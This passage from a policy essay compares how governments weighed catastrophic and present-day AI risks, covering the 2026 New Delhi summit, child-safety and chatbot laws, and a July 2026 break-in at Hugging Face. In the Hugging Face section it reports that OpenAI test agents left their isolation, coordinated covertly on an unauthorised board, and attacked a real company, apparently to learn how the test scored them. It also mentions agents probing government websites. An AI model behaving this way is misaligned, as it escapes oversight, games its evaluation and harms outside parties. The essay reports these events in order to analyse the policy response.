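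The third full summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration, which stresses that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. Bhavsar's *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (2026) lists the United States, China and Britain among them. The declaration's seven themes include economic growth, science, wider access to AI resources and worker training. Of the themes Bhavsar names, only secure and trusted systems is mainly about risk.

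Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". Many countries had hoped for a way to keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. That is a reasonable aim for a government whose citizens have little part in building frontier models, and the danger it addresses is being left behind.

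Across this sequence of summits, catastrophic risk lost ground, but present harms gained little of it. Some campaigners had feared that bias and fraud would dilute the focus on catastrophic risk and become central to the declarations. The Paris statement did mention human rights, but both summits gave more room to growth, jobs and access. Emergency management had no close parallel, because few officials saw floods or terrorism as a chance for economic growth. The host's power to choose the title and themes explains much of the change, and nothing had happened between 2023 and 2025 to show that advanced AI was less dangerous.

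Besides the official declarations, the summits also produced a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The Bletchley summit commissioned it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his team published a full edition just before the Paris summit. The British government relied on the report when it told Parliament that models themselves might become a source of danger, while civil society groups used it to show that experts took bias and privacy seriously. It is one of the few shared programmes in which both sides have found useful material.

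### Children and chatbots

Of the groups harmed by AI today, children have gained the most government attention, and their cases have had named victims. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. Within weeks the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they limited the harm that companion chatbots could do to young people.

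California then passed one of the first laws on the subject, SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also regularly remind them that the chatbot isn't human and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. The legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom several other AI bills in the same session, so his decisions allow a rough comparison between risks.

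| Bill | Subject | Governor's decision, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from the most powerful models | Signed |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots, suicide and minors | Signed |
| AB 1064 | Wider limits on chatbots that children may use | Vetoed |
| SB 7 | Automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk a year earlier, so that subject gained ground in 2025. Child safety gained too, and the agenda grew because neither law visibly took anything from the other. Visible victims do not guarantee a law, however. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it was so broad that it could end up barring minors from chatbots altogether.

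Newsom vetoed the bill about workers, saying its requirements were too broad. But new California regulations on discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect that October. Other states have also adopted some rules and delayed others. An Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI by employers took effect in January 2026. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI decisions about jobs, housing and credit, but in August 2025 its legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 after companies complained that they couldn't comply in time.

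Congress passed very little on AI in these years, but in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake pictures of them campaigned for it, and Melania Trump took up the cause. The administration had attacked AI regulation as a burden, and about two weeks after the signing it removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

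These cases count against the idea that vividness always helps the catastrophic threat. Agencies and legislatures in Britain, the EU and the United States acted on sexual images or child safety, while discrimination lost its place in Britain and on the European list. Like terrorism after 2001, the issues they acted on had sponsors. They also had an advantage that terrorism lacked, because child abuse and fraud were already crimes and lawmakers could extend rules that almost everybody supported. Discrimination is illegal too, but proving it requires statistics, and the employers and banks that would have to provide the remedy lobby effectively against the details.

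### Did the break-in at Hugging Face change priorities?

Until 2026 catastrophic AI risk had no event comparable to the deaths of these teenagers. Then, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them.

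The attack was sudden enough to be a focusing event, but it damaged computer systems instead of people. Americans had watched the attacks of 11 September as they happened, whereas outsiders learned about this attack in stages, and the most striking numbers came out on 26 August, six weeks after it.

It most clearly changed the kind of evidence available for loss of control. In 2025 Lutnick could tell his new centre to focus on demonstrable risks and leave loss of control off the list. After July 2026, officials could point to agents that had left a test environment and attacked a real company. Some sceptics would still classify this as a human security failure, which it also was, but an agency would now find it hard to call the risk purely speculative.

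Several later measures are directly linked to the break-in. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company over the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

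Other measures only look like consequences of the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies by September, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The EU's new powers began three weeks after the break-in, on a date legislators had chosen two years earlier. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, was complete by the spring, although it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

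The White House accord is the hardest to assign. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, committing the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its commitment to an external auditor still goes beyond California's SB 53, which makes developers describe how they use independent assessors but does not require an audit.

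The break-in probably contributed to the accord, but nobody can say how much, because so much else happened that month. On 1 September OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as its first with critical cyber capabilities. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction followed, and then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Trump had meanwhile dismissed the need for guardrails (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Because he didn't want regulation, he could either do nothing or accept promises that the companies were ready to make, and he accepted the promises.

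The federal response was more limited than the response to the 2001 attacks. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which added a new purpose for state grants, about six weeks after those attacks. Eleven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, the main federal result was an agreement that no court can enforce. The obvious reason is that the break-in did less harm. Another is that the president in 2001 wanted new powers, while the president in 2026 saw them as an obstacle to competing with China.

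Britain moved even less. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September lists no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one law and one regulator to cover all AI (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, 2026). If ministers accepted that proposal, Britain would have something close to an all-hazards programme for AI, and the same officials would have to divide their attention between bias and loss of control.

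So far there is little sign that the break-in displaced policies on other AI risks. The EU's ban on sexual images is still due in December, the Omnibus had postponed the rules on hiring before anyone knew the full extent of what OpenAI's agents had done, and California's chatbot law was already in force. But rogue agents dominated the news in September, which may have left less time for hearings on fraud or discrimination. Effects on budgets and staff will take longer to appear.

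Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October to lead what Gizmodo calls a Super Intelligence Force (*Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). If Clayton's office also oversees the accord, it will influence which risks the outside auditors examine. Audits could cover a company's treatment of children as easily as its control of AI agents, but given the force's name and Clayton's intelligence role, they will probably start with agents.
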